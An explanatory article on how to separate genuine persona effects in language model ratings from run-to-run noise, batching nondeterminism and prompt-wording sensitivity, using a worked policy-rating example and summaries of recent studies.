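# How to tell real persona effects from noise in language model judgments

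## What counts as a real change in a model's judgment?

A persona prompt tells a language model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an economist, a nurse or a conservative voter. Researchers use persona prompts to pilot surveys, rerun experiments and populate social simulations. Others use them to get judgments or advice from a chosen point of view. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, observe that it is easy to change a model's answers with a persona but hard to know what the change means.

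Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate 50 policy proposals, such as a carbon tax, a cap on hospital waiting times or a cut in import duties, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The model rates each proposal once when told to answer as an economist and once when told to answer as a nurse. The average rating is 0.2 points higher for the nurse.

That gap could have come from random sampling, because the model might have produced a different economist average if the researcher had asked again. It could also have come from the wording. If one prompt read "You are an economist" and the other "You are a caring nurse with long experience", the word "caring" or the extra length could have caused the difference. Or it could have come from the content of the personas, that is, what economists and nurses know and care about. All three can operate at once, so the researcher needs to know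 how much of the 0.2 each one caused.

### How a model draws an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, lay out the steps. The model computes a raw score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

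The software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the formula spreads the probability. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four candidate tokens that have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The top token's probability rises to 0.869 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at T = 2.

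If those four tokens were the ratings 5, 4, 6 and 2, the model at T = 1 would answer 5 in about 64 of 100 runs of the same prompt and give a different rating in the other 36. A model that writes out its reasoning before it rates has many more chances to diverge between runs, because one early token can change the rest of the argument.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces randomness because the software then normally takes the top token every time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it can distort the quantity under study. Suppose the model rates a policy proposal either 4 or 5, and the nurse persona raises the chance of a 5 from 45% to 55%. The long-run average rises by 0.1, but the temperature-zero rating rises by a full point. If the persona instead raises the chance from 55% to 95%, the average rises by 0.4, but the temperature-zero rating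 stays at 5.

### The terms, applied to the example

Each proposal is an item, each call to the model with a given prompt is a run, and the rating recorded from each run is a judgment. The researcher has 50 items and 100 runs.

Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads: it is the average squared distance from their mean. The nurse ratings vary partly because some proposals are more popular than others and partly because the same prompt can return a different number next time. Miller separates the two by writing a score as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the average the model would reach on item i over many runs and εᵢ is the luck of one run. The variance of an average over n items is then

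(Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]) / n

where σᵢ² is the run-to-run variance on item i. Running every prompt K times divides the σᵢ² part by K and leaves Var(x) where it was. A researcher who repeats each prompt 20 times has 1,000 ratings per persona but still only 50 proposals, and an analysis that treats the 1,000 as independent will look far more precise than it is.

The standard error is the typical distance between an average and the value it estimates. Since both personas rated the same 50 proposals, the researcher can subtract one persona's rating from the other's on each proposal. This removes whatever the two sets of ratings share, such as low scores for proposal 17. The standard error of the 0.2 average difference is the standard deviation of the 50 differences (the square root of their variance) divided by √50, which is about 7.

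A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.2 if the two prompts had the same long-run average and the test's other assumptions held. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists common misreadings, including the belief that a p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis (here, no difference) is true. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the personas are equivalent. No p-value from this comparison can show whether a difference comes from the prompts' wording or their content, because the prompts differ in both.

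The effect size is the magnitude of the difference, here 0.2 points. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the ratings makes it comparable across scales. It is easy to confuse with the p-value, which also depends on the number of observations. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* compares two groups with means of 10 and 12 and a standard deviation of 5. With three observations in each group, p is 0.65, and with 300 in each, it is 0.000001, although the difference is the same. Model runs cost little, so a researcher can collect enough of them to make almost any non-zero gap significant.

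Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The nurse persona might raise ratings of health proposals by a point and lower ratings of tax proposals by nearly as much. The average change would then be only 0.2 points, far from the effect on either topic. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) found an interaction in emotional support. A model told to respond as a friend endorsed the user's view of a situation more than one told to respond as a therapist, and the gap was 0.19 standard deviations larger when users were venting than when they wanted advice.

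### Five tests for a substantive effect

A substantive persona effect is a change in the conclusion that follows from what the persona means and recurs across runs, wordings and items. To count as one, the 0.2-point gap must pass five tests:

1. It exceeds run-to-run noise, the variation among answers to the identical prompt.
2. It exceeds wording variance, the variation among answers to prompts that differ in phrasing but are meant to say the same thing.
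3. It recurs on new items.
4. It reaches the conclusion and not only the style.
5. It is large enough to matter.

The natural check for noise is to run the same economist prompt in two batches and compare the results. Any gap between them is noise, because the prompt is the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea in a null test on two samples of one model. Such gaps are not always negligible. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate users, ran two models three times each on the same tasks, with more than 500 tasks in each of four settings. Two repeats of one model differed by 1.1 to 2.3 points on average and by as much as 4.7. On that benchmark, a two-point gap between single runs under two personas would not be unusual even if the personas had no effect. Some persona studies don't measure this noise.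 *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), for example, acknowledges that it did not estimate variance across repeated runs, random seeds or paraphrases.

A persona effect can exceed sampling noise and still depend on how the prompt is worded. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open-weight models. They crossed five personas with five equivalent versions each of the persona text, the task instruction, the question and the answer symbols (such as 1 to 5 or A to E). They eliminated sampling noise by reading the answer probabilities directly instead of drawing answers. Even so, on a substantial share of questions, the changes that preserved meaning accounted for more of the explained variation than the personas did. In most models, changes to the task instruction and the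 answer symbols had larger effects than rewording the persona, so a researcher who paraphrases only the persona text will underestimate how much such changes affect the results.

A persona can affect a model's answers more than the prompt's wording does. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the persona explained about 90% of the variance and the prompt design less than 1%. But the personas differed in intensity and the outcome was an ADHD score, so the persona description nearly determined the answer. Describing the persona as an "economist" does much less to determine a model's answer about a waiting-time cap.

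An effect that survives rewording may still depend on the choice of items. If ten of the 50 proposals concern hospitals, the nurse persona may produce the same 0.2 difference under every phrasing but have no effect on a list of proposals about fisheries. *The Story Shapes the Agent*, a 2026 paper, tested ten personas in three investigation games with the same actions, stages and resource limits but different stories: a disease outbreak, an IT fault and a murder. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in behaviour as the persona did. The persona effects that did carry over between stories came from descriptions whose words matched the available actions. Removing those words from one persona that had transferred well cut its consistency across stories by 95%.

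A persona can also change the wording of every new response without changing the judgment. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) scored models separately on whether they adopted a role's register, whether they kept it up, and whether the response reflected the role's perspective. Most did well on register and consistency but generally worse on perspective. In the policy example, a model playing a nurse might mention patients in every justification but give the same ratings as it does when playing an economist. This is unlikely to mislead a researcher who collects only numerical ratings, because a number leaves little room for style. The risk is greater if the model answers in prose and a second model converts the prose to a score, because the second model may mistake a warmer tone for stronger support.

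The last test is size, and the effect reported in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) fails only this test. The personas in this study were those of the people writing to the system. Two models, instructed to preserve every fact, rewrote consumer complaints in the styles of writers of different ages, education levels and social status. Three AI systems then chose a remedy for each complaint. Older, college-educated and higher-status styles drew slightly more generous remedies. This effect on the decision itself was reliable and replicated on new complaints, but no gap in the rate of monetary remedies exceeded 0.5 percentage points. The systems were not simply unresponsive, since changes to relevant facts moved them 49 to 387 times as much as style did. A change like this, which ought to alter the judgment, is called a positive control.

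Whether half a percentage point is small depends on the use. Across a million complaints from each group, it would amount to 5,000 payments. The importance of the 0.2 points on the policy scale also depends on the use. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns of statistically significant shifts in ratings that are all within 0.3 points of one another on a 7-point scale. If a ministry funds the ten best-rated proposals, a uniform shift of 0.2 changes nothing, because the ranking stays the same. But if it funds every proposal that averages 5 or more over repeated runs, the same shift determines whether proposals just below 5 are funded.

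### Changed, more accurate, or more lifelike

The five tests help determine whether a persona changes the model's answer. They don't establish whether the persona makes the answer more accurate, or whether the answer matches what real people of that kind would give, though people often assume they do. Lin similarly distinguishes between using a model as a tool, describing its behaviour and simulating humans with it, and argues that each claim needs its own evidence.

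A model's rating of a carbon tax can't be scored for accuracy, because there is no correct rating. Even where correct answers exist, a persona can change many of the model's answers without changing its score, if as many go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, therefore track which questions a persona gets right as well as how many. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, though one model did significantly worse on 22% of the tasks when it answered as a narrow specialist. Irrelevant persona details, such as a name or a favourite colour, cut performance by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases.

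The size of a persona's effect also depends on the model. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of other models' answers. A lenient persona lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 10 points but changed Qwen3-14B's by about 0.1 points.

A persona can have a real effect on a model's judgments and still not match real people, because the effect can be too large. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents from the attributes of real participants in the European Social Survey. On a common scale, the persona accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance in the models' answers as in the real participants' answers. A nurse persona could therefore pass all five tests and still give ratings far more typical of nurses than most real nurses would give.

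## How much do answers vary when the prompt stays the same?

A researcher who sends the economist prompt twice may get two different ratings of the same carbon tax. The software may have drawn a different token, the hardware may have computed slightly different probabilities, or the provider may have changed the model between the calls. Setting the temperature to zero addresses only the first cause.

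### Noise that remains at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the answer normally changes only if the token scores do. Scores can change because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. But if the machine adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

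Servers group requests from different users into batches, and the order in which the arithmetic routines add numbers depends on the batch size. Hydari and Iqbal cite the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which argues that these routines can return identical results for inputs of a fixed shape and that the variation users see often comes from changes in the batch. Willison (2025) quotes the same work, in which the company attributes the variation mainly to changes in server load, and hence in batch size. A researcher who uses a commercial service can't control the load from other users.

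Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect of batching on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, at 32,640 token positions. When they ran each text alone twice, the top token never changed. When they ran the texts in batches of 32, it changed at 62 positions, or 0.19%. At all 62, the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, a gap found at only 4.3% of positions overall. Batching therefore matters mainly where the top two options are nearly tied, say a rating of 4 and a rating of 5. In a separate comparison of number formats, a coarse 16-bit format produced 320 changes, a finer 16-bit format 45, and a 32-bit format none.

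Even a rate of 0.19% can matter, because a long answer contains hundreds of tokens and each depends on those before it. Without their proposed remedy, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of answers to grade-school maths problems differed in at least one token between a solo run and a batch of 32. The noise can also disappear at some text lengths. With texts of 512 tokens, batching had no effect at any batch size they tried, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 shifted the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the positions. A researcher who finds no noise at one prompt length may still find it with a longer persona description.

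Changes at the provider are harder to detect. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may switch to a new version or a fine-tuned variant without notice and keep the same model name. If the researcher collects the economist ratings on Monday and the nurse ratings on Thursday, an update on Wednesday will look like a persona effect. Alternating the two prompts within one session guards against this, because an update then affects both personas about equally.

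### How often fixed judge models change their verdicts

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured how much these sources matter for judge models, which read a question and two answers and pick the better answer or declare a tie. Ayyagari kept four judges at a fixed version and temperature zero, and had each one compare the same pairs of answers ten times.

Two runs of the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, disagreed on average on 4.9% of comparisons in Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts. All ten verdicts agreed on 87.5% of the comparisons, and two runs disagreed about 40% of the time on the remaining 12.5%. Across the judges and the two benchmarks that used such comparisons, the average disagreement rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

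Suppose a researcher gives Gemini the persona of a strict teacher, and 5% of its verdicts differ from those it gave without a persona. About as many would have differed if the researcher had repeated the original prompt.

Much of the noise cancelled out when Ayyagari added up the verdicts to rank ten models, but researchers can't assume that it always will. Gemini put the same five models on top in every run. Sonnet 4.5 was less stable, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of the pairs of runs.

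Ayyagari did not isolate the causes, and batching is only one candidate. The provider may also have returned some stored verdicts instead of computing new ones, so the true rates could be higher. Turning off caching, where the provider allows it, avoids this problem when repeating a prompt to measure noise. Adding a random string to each prompt also prevents this reuse, but then the prompts are no longer identical.

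### What a single answer leaves out

Even if none of this happened and temperature zero returned the same rating every time, that rating wouldn't show how likely the other ratings were. The output would be a 5 whether the model gave that rating a probability of 55% or 95%.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a way to see where the uncertainty goes. Wang divides the variance of a score into the same two parts as Miller's formula and names them:

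total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction noise is the variation between runs of the same prompt. Data noise comes from the choice of items. A different set of 50 equally suitable policy proposals would have given a different average.

Suppose the model answers yes or no to each of 50 proposals. It says yes to half of them with probability 60% and to the other half with probability 40%. Scoring yes as 1 and no as 0, the prediction variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the data variance is 0.01, for a total of 0.25. At temperature zero, the model always says yes to the first half and always no to the second. The prediction variance falls to zero and the data variance rises to 0.25, so the total stays the same.

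With one run per proposal, the share of yes answers has a standard error of about 7 percentage points in both cases. At the normal temperature, 24 runs per proposal would cut the prediction part to 0.01 and the standard error to 2 points. At temperature zero, extra runs would not reduce the standard error, because noise that averaging could remove has become noise that only more proposals can reduce. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Prediction noise was the larger part at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

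### Sampling answers or reading their probabilities

Repeated sampling works with any model, but it converges slowly. If the model gives a rating of 5 with probability 64%, the share of 5s has a standard error of 15 percentage points in ten runs and still about 5 points in 100 runs.

Some providers report the probabilities of the possible next tokens, and then one call can replace many. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, used both methods on ratings from 0 to 5. They read the probability pₙ of each digit n and computed the mean rating and its variance directly:

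μ = Σ n·pₙ  and  σ² = Σ (n − μ)²·pₙ

They could also use the probabilities at one temperature to calculate the model's behavior at others. They compared the calculated results with 50 actual runs per prompt at three temperatures, and the two methods agreed well. OpenAI's service returned only the 20 most likely tokens, which sometimes left out a digit, but filling the gaps in two different ways barely changed the results.

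The method works in fewer cases than sampling because it needs the rating to come first in the response. If the model reasons before it rates, the digit probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to write, so reading them once misses the ratings that other reasoning would have led to.

The probabilities themselves are also noisy. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts repeatedly on four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, in batches with other prompts. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. Reading probabilities, as Schwager and colleagues did in their questionnaire study, removes the randomness of sampling but not this numerical variation. A few repeated readings will show whether it is large enough to matter.

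### Why both personas should rate the same items

Comparing the nurse and the economist proposal by proposal removes the variation that their ratings share. How much precision this adds depends on the covariance, the last term in the variance of the difference between two sets of scores A and B:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large when both personas rate the same proposals high and the same ones low.

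To see how much pairing helps, assume that each persona's long-run ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 across proposals and that repeated ratings of one proposal have a standard deviation of 0.5. Assume also that the gap between the personas varies from proposal to proposal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The precision of the comparison then depends on the design:

| Design (50 proposals per persona) | Variance of a difference | Standard error | Smallest gap with p < 0.05 |
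|---|---|---|---|
| Different proposals, 1 run each | 5.00 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Different proposals, 10 runs each | 4.55 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Same proposals, 1 run each | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Same proposals, 10 runs each | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Only the last design would detect the 0.2-point gap between nurse and economist. Ten runs help little when the personas judge different proposals, because most of the variation comes from the proposals, but they help a good deal once pairing removes that variation. Even unlimited runs would lower the threshold only to 0.14 points, so detecting a smaller gap would require more proposals.

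Wang gives similar figures for real models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When about half the problems are solved, an unpaired comparison with one run needs a gap of 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. In most of the paired comparisons Wang examined, prediction noise exceeded data noise, so averaging helped. However, all of those tests had correct answers, and persona ratings may behave differently.

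Wang also shows how to estimate run-to-run noise. The better method is to compute the variance of the repeated ratings on each item and then average over items. Measuring how much the overall average moves between runs is less precise, because five runs give only five averages. In a simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on overall averages had about 500 times the variance of the per-item estimate. The two-batch check of the economist prompt is therefore a useful first look, but the ratings of individual proposals contain far more information about the noise.

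### A hundred personas and thirty moral questions

Costa, Alves and Vicente had 15 models answer the same questions ten times while playing each of 100 personas. The personas were short descriptions from an existing collection, such as "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora". The questions were the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure concern for harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers sent each question in a separate call at a temperature of 0.1 and told the model to begin with a rating from 0 to 5. This came to 30,000 requests per model.

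The study summarises each model with two numbers, moral robustness (R) and moral susceptibility (S). For persona p and question q, let μ be the long-run average rating and σ the standard deviation across runs. R is 1 divided by the average σ over all pairs of persona and question, so a high R means the model's ratings vary little between runs. S measures how much average ratings differ between personas. It is the standard deviation of μ across the 100 personas, calculated for each question and then averaged over the 30 questions.

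Robustness varied about 33-fold across models, from 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Susceptibility varied only 1.6-fold, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03), so how much a model's answers vary between runs is a poor predictor of how much personas change them.

The 33-fold figure needs some care because R is a reciprocal, so it grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. In rating points, the average standard deviation was only 0.31 even for DeepSeek V3, the noisiest model, and 0.009 for Sonnet 4.5. The ratio also depends on the temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 turns a 55 to 45 choice into about 88 to 12. Costa and colleagues examined five OpenAI models across temperatures and found that the differences in robustness grew as the temperature fell.

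The company that made a model accounted for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of R. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. This is a conjecture, because they compared only finished models. Later work shows, however, that further training can greatly change the noise. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four models on additional computer code and repeated the questionnaire. Robustness fell by 60% on average after training on secure code and by 75% after training on insecure code. An unannounced update could therefore change a model's noise as well as its average answers.

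The size of the variation changed too. After training on secure code, about 70% of the persona–question pairs with varying answers had answers that differed by only one scale point. After training on insecure code, the answers differed by two points or more in 49% to 74% of such pairs, depending on the model. The average alone doesn't show this, since a model that alternates between 1 and 5 and one that nearly always answers 3 can both average 3.

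### How much of the persona variance is run-to-run noise?

Nobody observes the long-run average μ. The study estimates it from ten ratings, and the estimate misses by a random amount with variance σ²/10. These errors spread the persona averages further apart than the true averages are. With n runs, and to a close approximation,

observed variance between persona means = true variance between personas + σ²/n

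Even 100 identical personas would therefore show some variance. Subtracting an estimate of σ²/n corrects for it.

The published values of R and S give a rough idea of its size. For DeepSeek V3, the noisiest model, the average σ is 1/3.27 = 0.306. Its square divided by ten is 0.0094. The observed variance between personas is about S² = 0.698² = 0.487, so noise makes up about 2% of it. The same calculation for other models gives smaller shares:

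| Model | R | Average σ (1/R) | S | Estimated noise share of S² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.751 | under 0.01% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.96 | 0.100 | 1.043 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.86 | 0.078 | 0.663 | 0.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.59 | 0.218 | 0.667 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.27 | 0.306 | 0.698 | 1.9% |

These shares are approximate. Squaring an average standard deviation gives less than the average variance, particularly if a few questions produce most of the noise. If no set of ten ratings spanned more than one scale point, the true share for DeepSeek V3 could be at most about 3%, but a wider spread would allow a larger share. S is also an average of standard deviations, so S² somewhat understates the persona variance, which has the opposite effect on the shares.

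Noise was a small part of the total because the study used ten runs and very different personas. With a single run per question, noise would have made up about 16% of DeepSeek V3's apparent persona variance. Its share would also be larger for personas that differ less. In the policy example, suppose the true average gap over the 50 proposals is 0.2 and repeated ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5. Noise then makes up a fifth of the expected squared gap with one run per proposal, and about 2% with ten.

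So the differences Costa and colleagues found between persona prompts are mostly not run-to-run noise. But each persona had only one wording, so the variance between personas combines differences in meaning with differences in wording, and the design can't separate the two. For example, some descriptions are in the third person and others in the first, and one is a few words long while another lists a named economist's academic posts.

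The most extreme personas probably do differ in substance. On the purity questions, a traditionalist with firm views about when to celebrate Christmas averaged 4.40 across models, and a sceptical statistician averaged 1.02. Rephrasing the descriptions is unlikely to explain a gap of 3.4 points on a 5-point range, but it might explain a gap of half a point. A high R does not rule out wording effects, since a model can reliably give one rating for a description and a different rating for its paraphrase. Running each prompt ten thousand times would reduce σ²/n almost to zero but leave the wording variance unchanged.

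## How much do answers move when only the wording changes?

To measure wording variance, a researcher needs several prompts that differ in form but mean the same thing. Someone who wants an economist's rating of a carbon tax could change the prompt in at least four ways:

| Change | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "You are an economist" | "You work as an economist" |
| Format | All options on one line | One option per line |
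| Option symbols | 1 to 7 | A to G |
| Option order | Strongly oppose comes first | Strongly support comes first |

Answers often change with details of the prompt even though the task is the same, which is known as prompt sensitivity. Lin gives an example from research on moral dilemmas, where GPT models had seemed to favour saving more lives and to prioritise humans over animals. Oh and Demberg (2025) reversed many of these preferences by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Option order can matter too. When Priest reversed the order for one of the systems that handled consumer complaints, the answer probabilities moved almost three times as far as when the system scored the identical text again.

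### Early findings on formatting

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, gave models a few solved examples before each question and changed only the format of the prompt. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Models remained sensitive to format even when they were larger, saw more examples or had undergone instruction tuning (training to follow instructions). Formats that worked well for one model often didn't for another, so a researcher can't assume a format will carry over.

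The 76 points were an extreme case in a 2023 model, but later models are sensitive too. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful typo or spacing change cut accuracy by an average of 9.3 points for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, and 6.5 for Claude. The most harmful paraphrase cut it by 5.7 points for GPT-5 and 0.4 for Claude. Each prompt ran only once, so these drops include some run-to-run noise, and picking the worst of several noisy scores exaggerates them. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its standardised language may have made the questions easier than human rewording would.

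Romanou and colleagues count adding a persona as one of the changes that preserve meaning, since "You are a nurse" doesn't alter the right answer to a physics question. In a persona study, researchers are testing the effect of the persona itself, so they have to vary both the persona and the wording in the same experiment to find out whether the persona matters more.

### 625 ways to ask one question

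The questionnaire study by Schwager and colleagues used five personas and five versions of each of four other parts of the prompt. One persona was Antonia Crockett, a 28-year-old who likes street photography, yoga and late-night coding. The questionnaire item "Is talkative", for example, also appeared as "Has a lot to say" and "Is often chatting", and the answer symbols were 1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5. All combinations of the versions gave 5⁴ = 625 prompts for each persona and item, or 3,125 per item across the five personas.

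Each prompt yields a probability for each of the five answers. To compare two prompts, the study uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement of probability, in scale steps, that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose one prompt leads to a rating of 3 or 4 with 50% probability each, and another leads to 4 or 5 with 50% each. Moving the 50% at 3 up to 5 makes them identical, so the distance is 0.5 × 2 = 1 step. On an ordered scale, the general formula is

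W₁ = Σₖ |F(k) − G(k)|

where F(k) and G(k) are the probabilities that each prompt gives to answer k or lower. The distance also captures differences that an average misses: a constant 3 is 2 steps away from an even mix of 1s and 5s.

On the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item personality questionnaire, answers to two equivalent prompts for the same persona and item differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 steps on the five-point scale, depending on the model. For comparison, the average difference would be 1.6 steps if each prompt made the model always give one answer, picked at random from the five. Any two of the 625 prompts typically differ in three or four parts, so rewording a single part changes the answers less.

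Schwager and colleagues also varied one part of the prompt at a time. The Qwen models were especially sensitive to the task instruction, and the Llama models to the answer symbols. Some very small models gave nearly the same answers when certain parts changed, but the persona hardly affected their answers either, so this stability was not a sign of robustness.

### Dividing the variation between persona and prompt

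The next step is to divide the variation among the five components. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between the answers to prompts i and j, the total variation over N prompts is

SS(total) = (1/N) Σ dᵢⱼ², summed over all pairs of prompts

To find the share that belongs to one component, such as the answer symbols, the researcher groups the prompts by symbol set, applies the same formula inside each group and adds up the results. This gives SS(within), the variation that remains when the symbols are the same. The component's share is then

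R² = (SS(total) − SS(within)) / SS(total)

Suppose there are only four prompts, and the model's answer to each one never varies. On the 7-point policy scale, the economist gives a 3 when the options are digits and a 5 when they are letters, and the nurse gives a 4 and a 6. The squared distances between the six pairs of answers add up to 20, so the total variation is 20/4 = 5. Within each persona, the two answers are 2 steps apart, which contributes 2²/2 = 2 per persona and 4 in all. The persona's share is therefore (5 − 4)/5 = 20%. Within each symbol set, the two answers are 1 step apart, which contributes 1²/2 = 0.5 per set and 1 in all, so the symbols' share is (5 − 1)/5 = 80%.

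The artifact share compares the parts of the prompt that shouldn't matter with the persona:

artifact share = (sum of R² for the equivalent changes) / (that sum + R² for the persona)

The study's artifact share is the proportion of the explained variation in answers that comes from the persona wording, instruction, item wording and answer symbols combined. The persona itself accounts for the rest. A share above 50% means that these four components together explain more than the persona, though each one alone may explain less. If all five components explained equal amounts, the artifact share would be 80%.

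The denominator includes only variation that a single component explains. If letters instead raised the economist's rating from 3 to 5 and lowered the nurse's from 5 to 3, both shares would be zero even though every rating had changed. Schwager and colleagues report that such interactions left a large part of the variation unexplained.

In models with fewer than a billion parameters, the persona explained almost nothing. The persona's share grew with model size, but even at 14 billion parameters, some Big Five items had an artifact share above 50%. The results were worse on the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire about narcissism, manipulation and callousness, where the median item had an artifact share between 80% and 100% for most models.

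*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) gave simulated experiment participants the same demographic facts in three forms, such as a bulleted list or running text, and compared the spread in scores with the spread across four ways of designing the participants. For DeepSeek V3.2, scores varied across the three forms by 1.3 points in one experiment and 13.3 in another, and across the four designs by 8.1 and 24.4 points. Wording mattered less than design in both experiments, but a 13-point difference could still be mistaken for a persona effect.

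### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. If the correct answer is B and the model writes "the second option", a program that searches for the letter B will mark it wrong. A new template can therefore change the score just by changing how a model phrases the same answer.

One study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. A common scoring method takes the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, regardless of what it writes. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model judged whether the written answer was correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised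 equivalent expressions ranked the models about as stably as the judge did, so flexible rules can also solve the problem. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) likewise found that crediting each answer option with the score of its best paraphrase narrowed performance gaps, by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the ARC benchmarks.

An average can stay stable while many answers change, because gains and losses cancel out. When human annotators checked a sample of the answers in Hua and colleagues' study, they judged the answers to 27% of questions right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others.

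Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* when they reworded the questions themselves. On 37% of the questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the median model was right under some wordings and wrong under others. Yet ranking the models by their average score over all wordings gave almost the same order as ranking them by their score on the original wording. Hua and colleagues are therefore right about averages over many questions with correct answers, but a researcher who interprets a persona's ratings on ten hospital proposals can't count on the effects of wording to cancel out.

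If a judge model replaces rigid scoring rules, the wording of its prompt can matter too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines this sensitivity using judge prompts with different wording, such as those that begin "You are an expert evaluator" or "Act as a judge". Simpler scoring tools can be uneven too. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) ran a sentiment classifier on answers about brands in eight languages. English answers made up 13% of the total but received 88% of the negative scores. The data don't establish whether the answers themselves differed between languages or the classifier treated them differently.

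The objection applies only partly to the questionnaire study. Schwager and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer symbols, which can differ from what a model would write. But Qwen3-8B gave only 0.1% of its probability to anything other than the permitted symbols, and its answers still moved by 0.63 steps on average. Better scoring also can't help when a model clearly writes 3 under one wording and 4 under another.

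### Small models and thin personas

The models in the questionnaire study had at most 14 billion parameters and ran with reasoning switched off. Larger models might do better, but within the study, size helped in only some model families. From the smallest to the largest model, the average distance between answers to equivalent prompts fell from 1.05 to 0.58 steps in the Qwen family but rose from 0.50 to 0.59 in the Ministral family.

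Reasoning doesn't reliably make answers more stable across wordings. When Faghih and colleagues switched it on in six Qwen3 models, the share of problems answered correctly under every wording rose from 70.5% to 78.3% on grade-school maths but fell from 51.6% to 40.6% on MMLU. These tests had correct answers and no personas, so we still don't know how much wording changes the ratings a large reasoning model gives when it plays a persona such as a nurse.

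The persona descriptions may also have included too little about the traits. Antonia's, for example, gives few clues about whether she starts quarrels. If all five personas imply similar answers to an item, the persona can explain little of the variation, and the artifact share will be high even if the wording has only a small effect. *Stable Personas*, by contrast, used descriptions that nearly determined the answers. An artifact share therefore applies to a particular combination of model, questionnaire and personas, and needs to be measured again if any of them changes.

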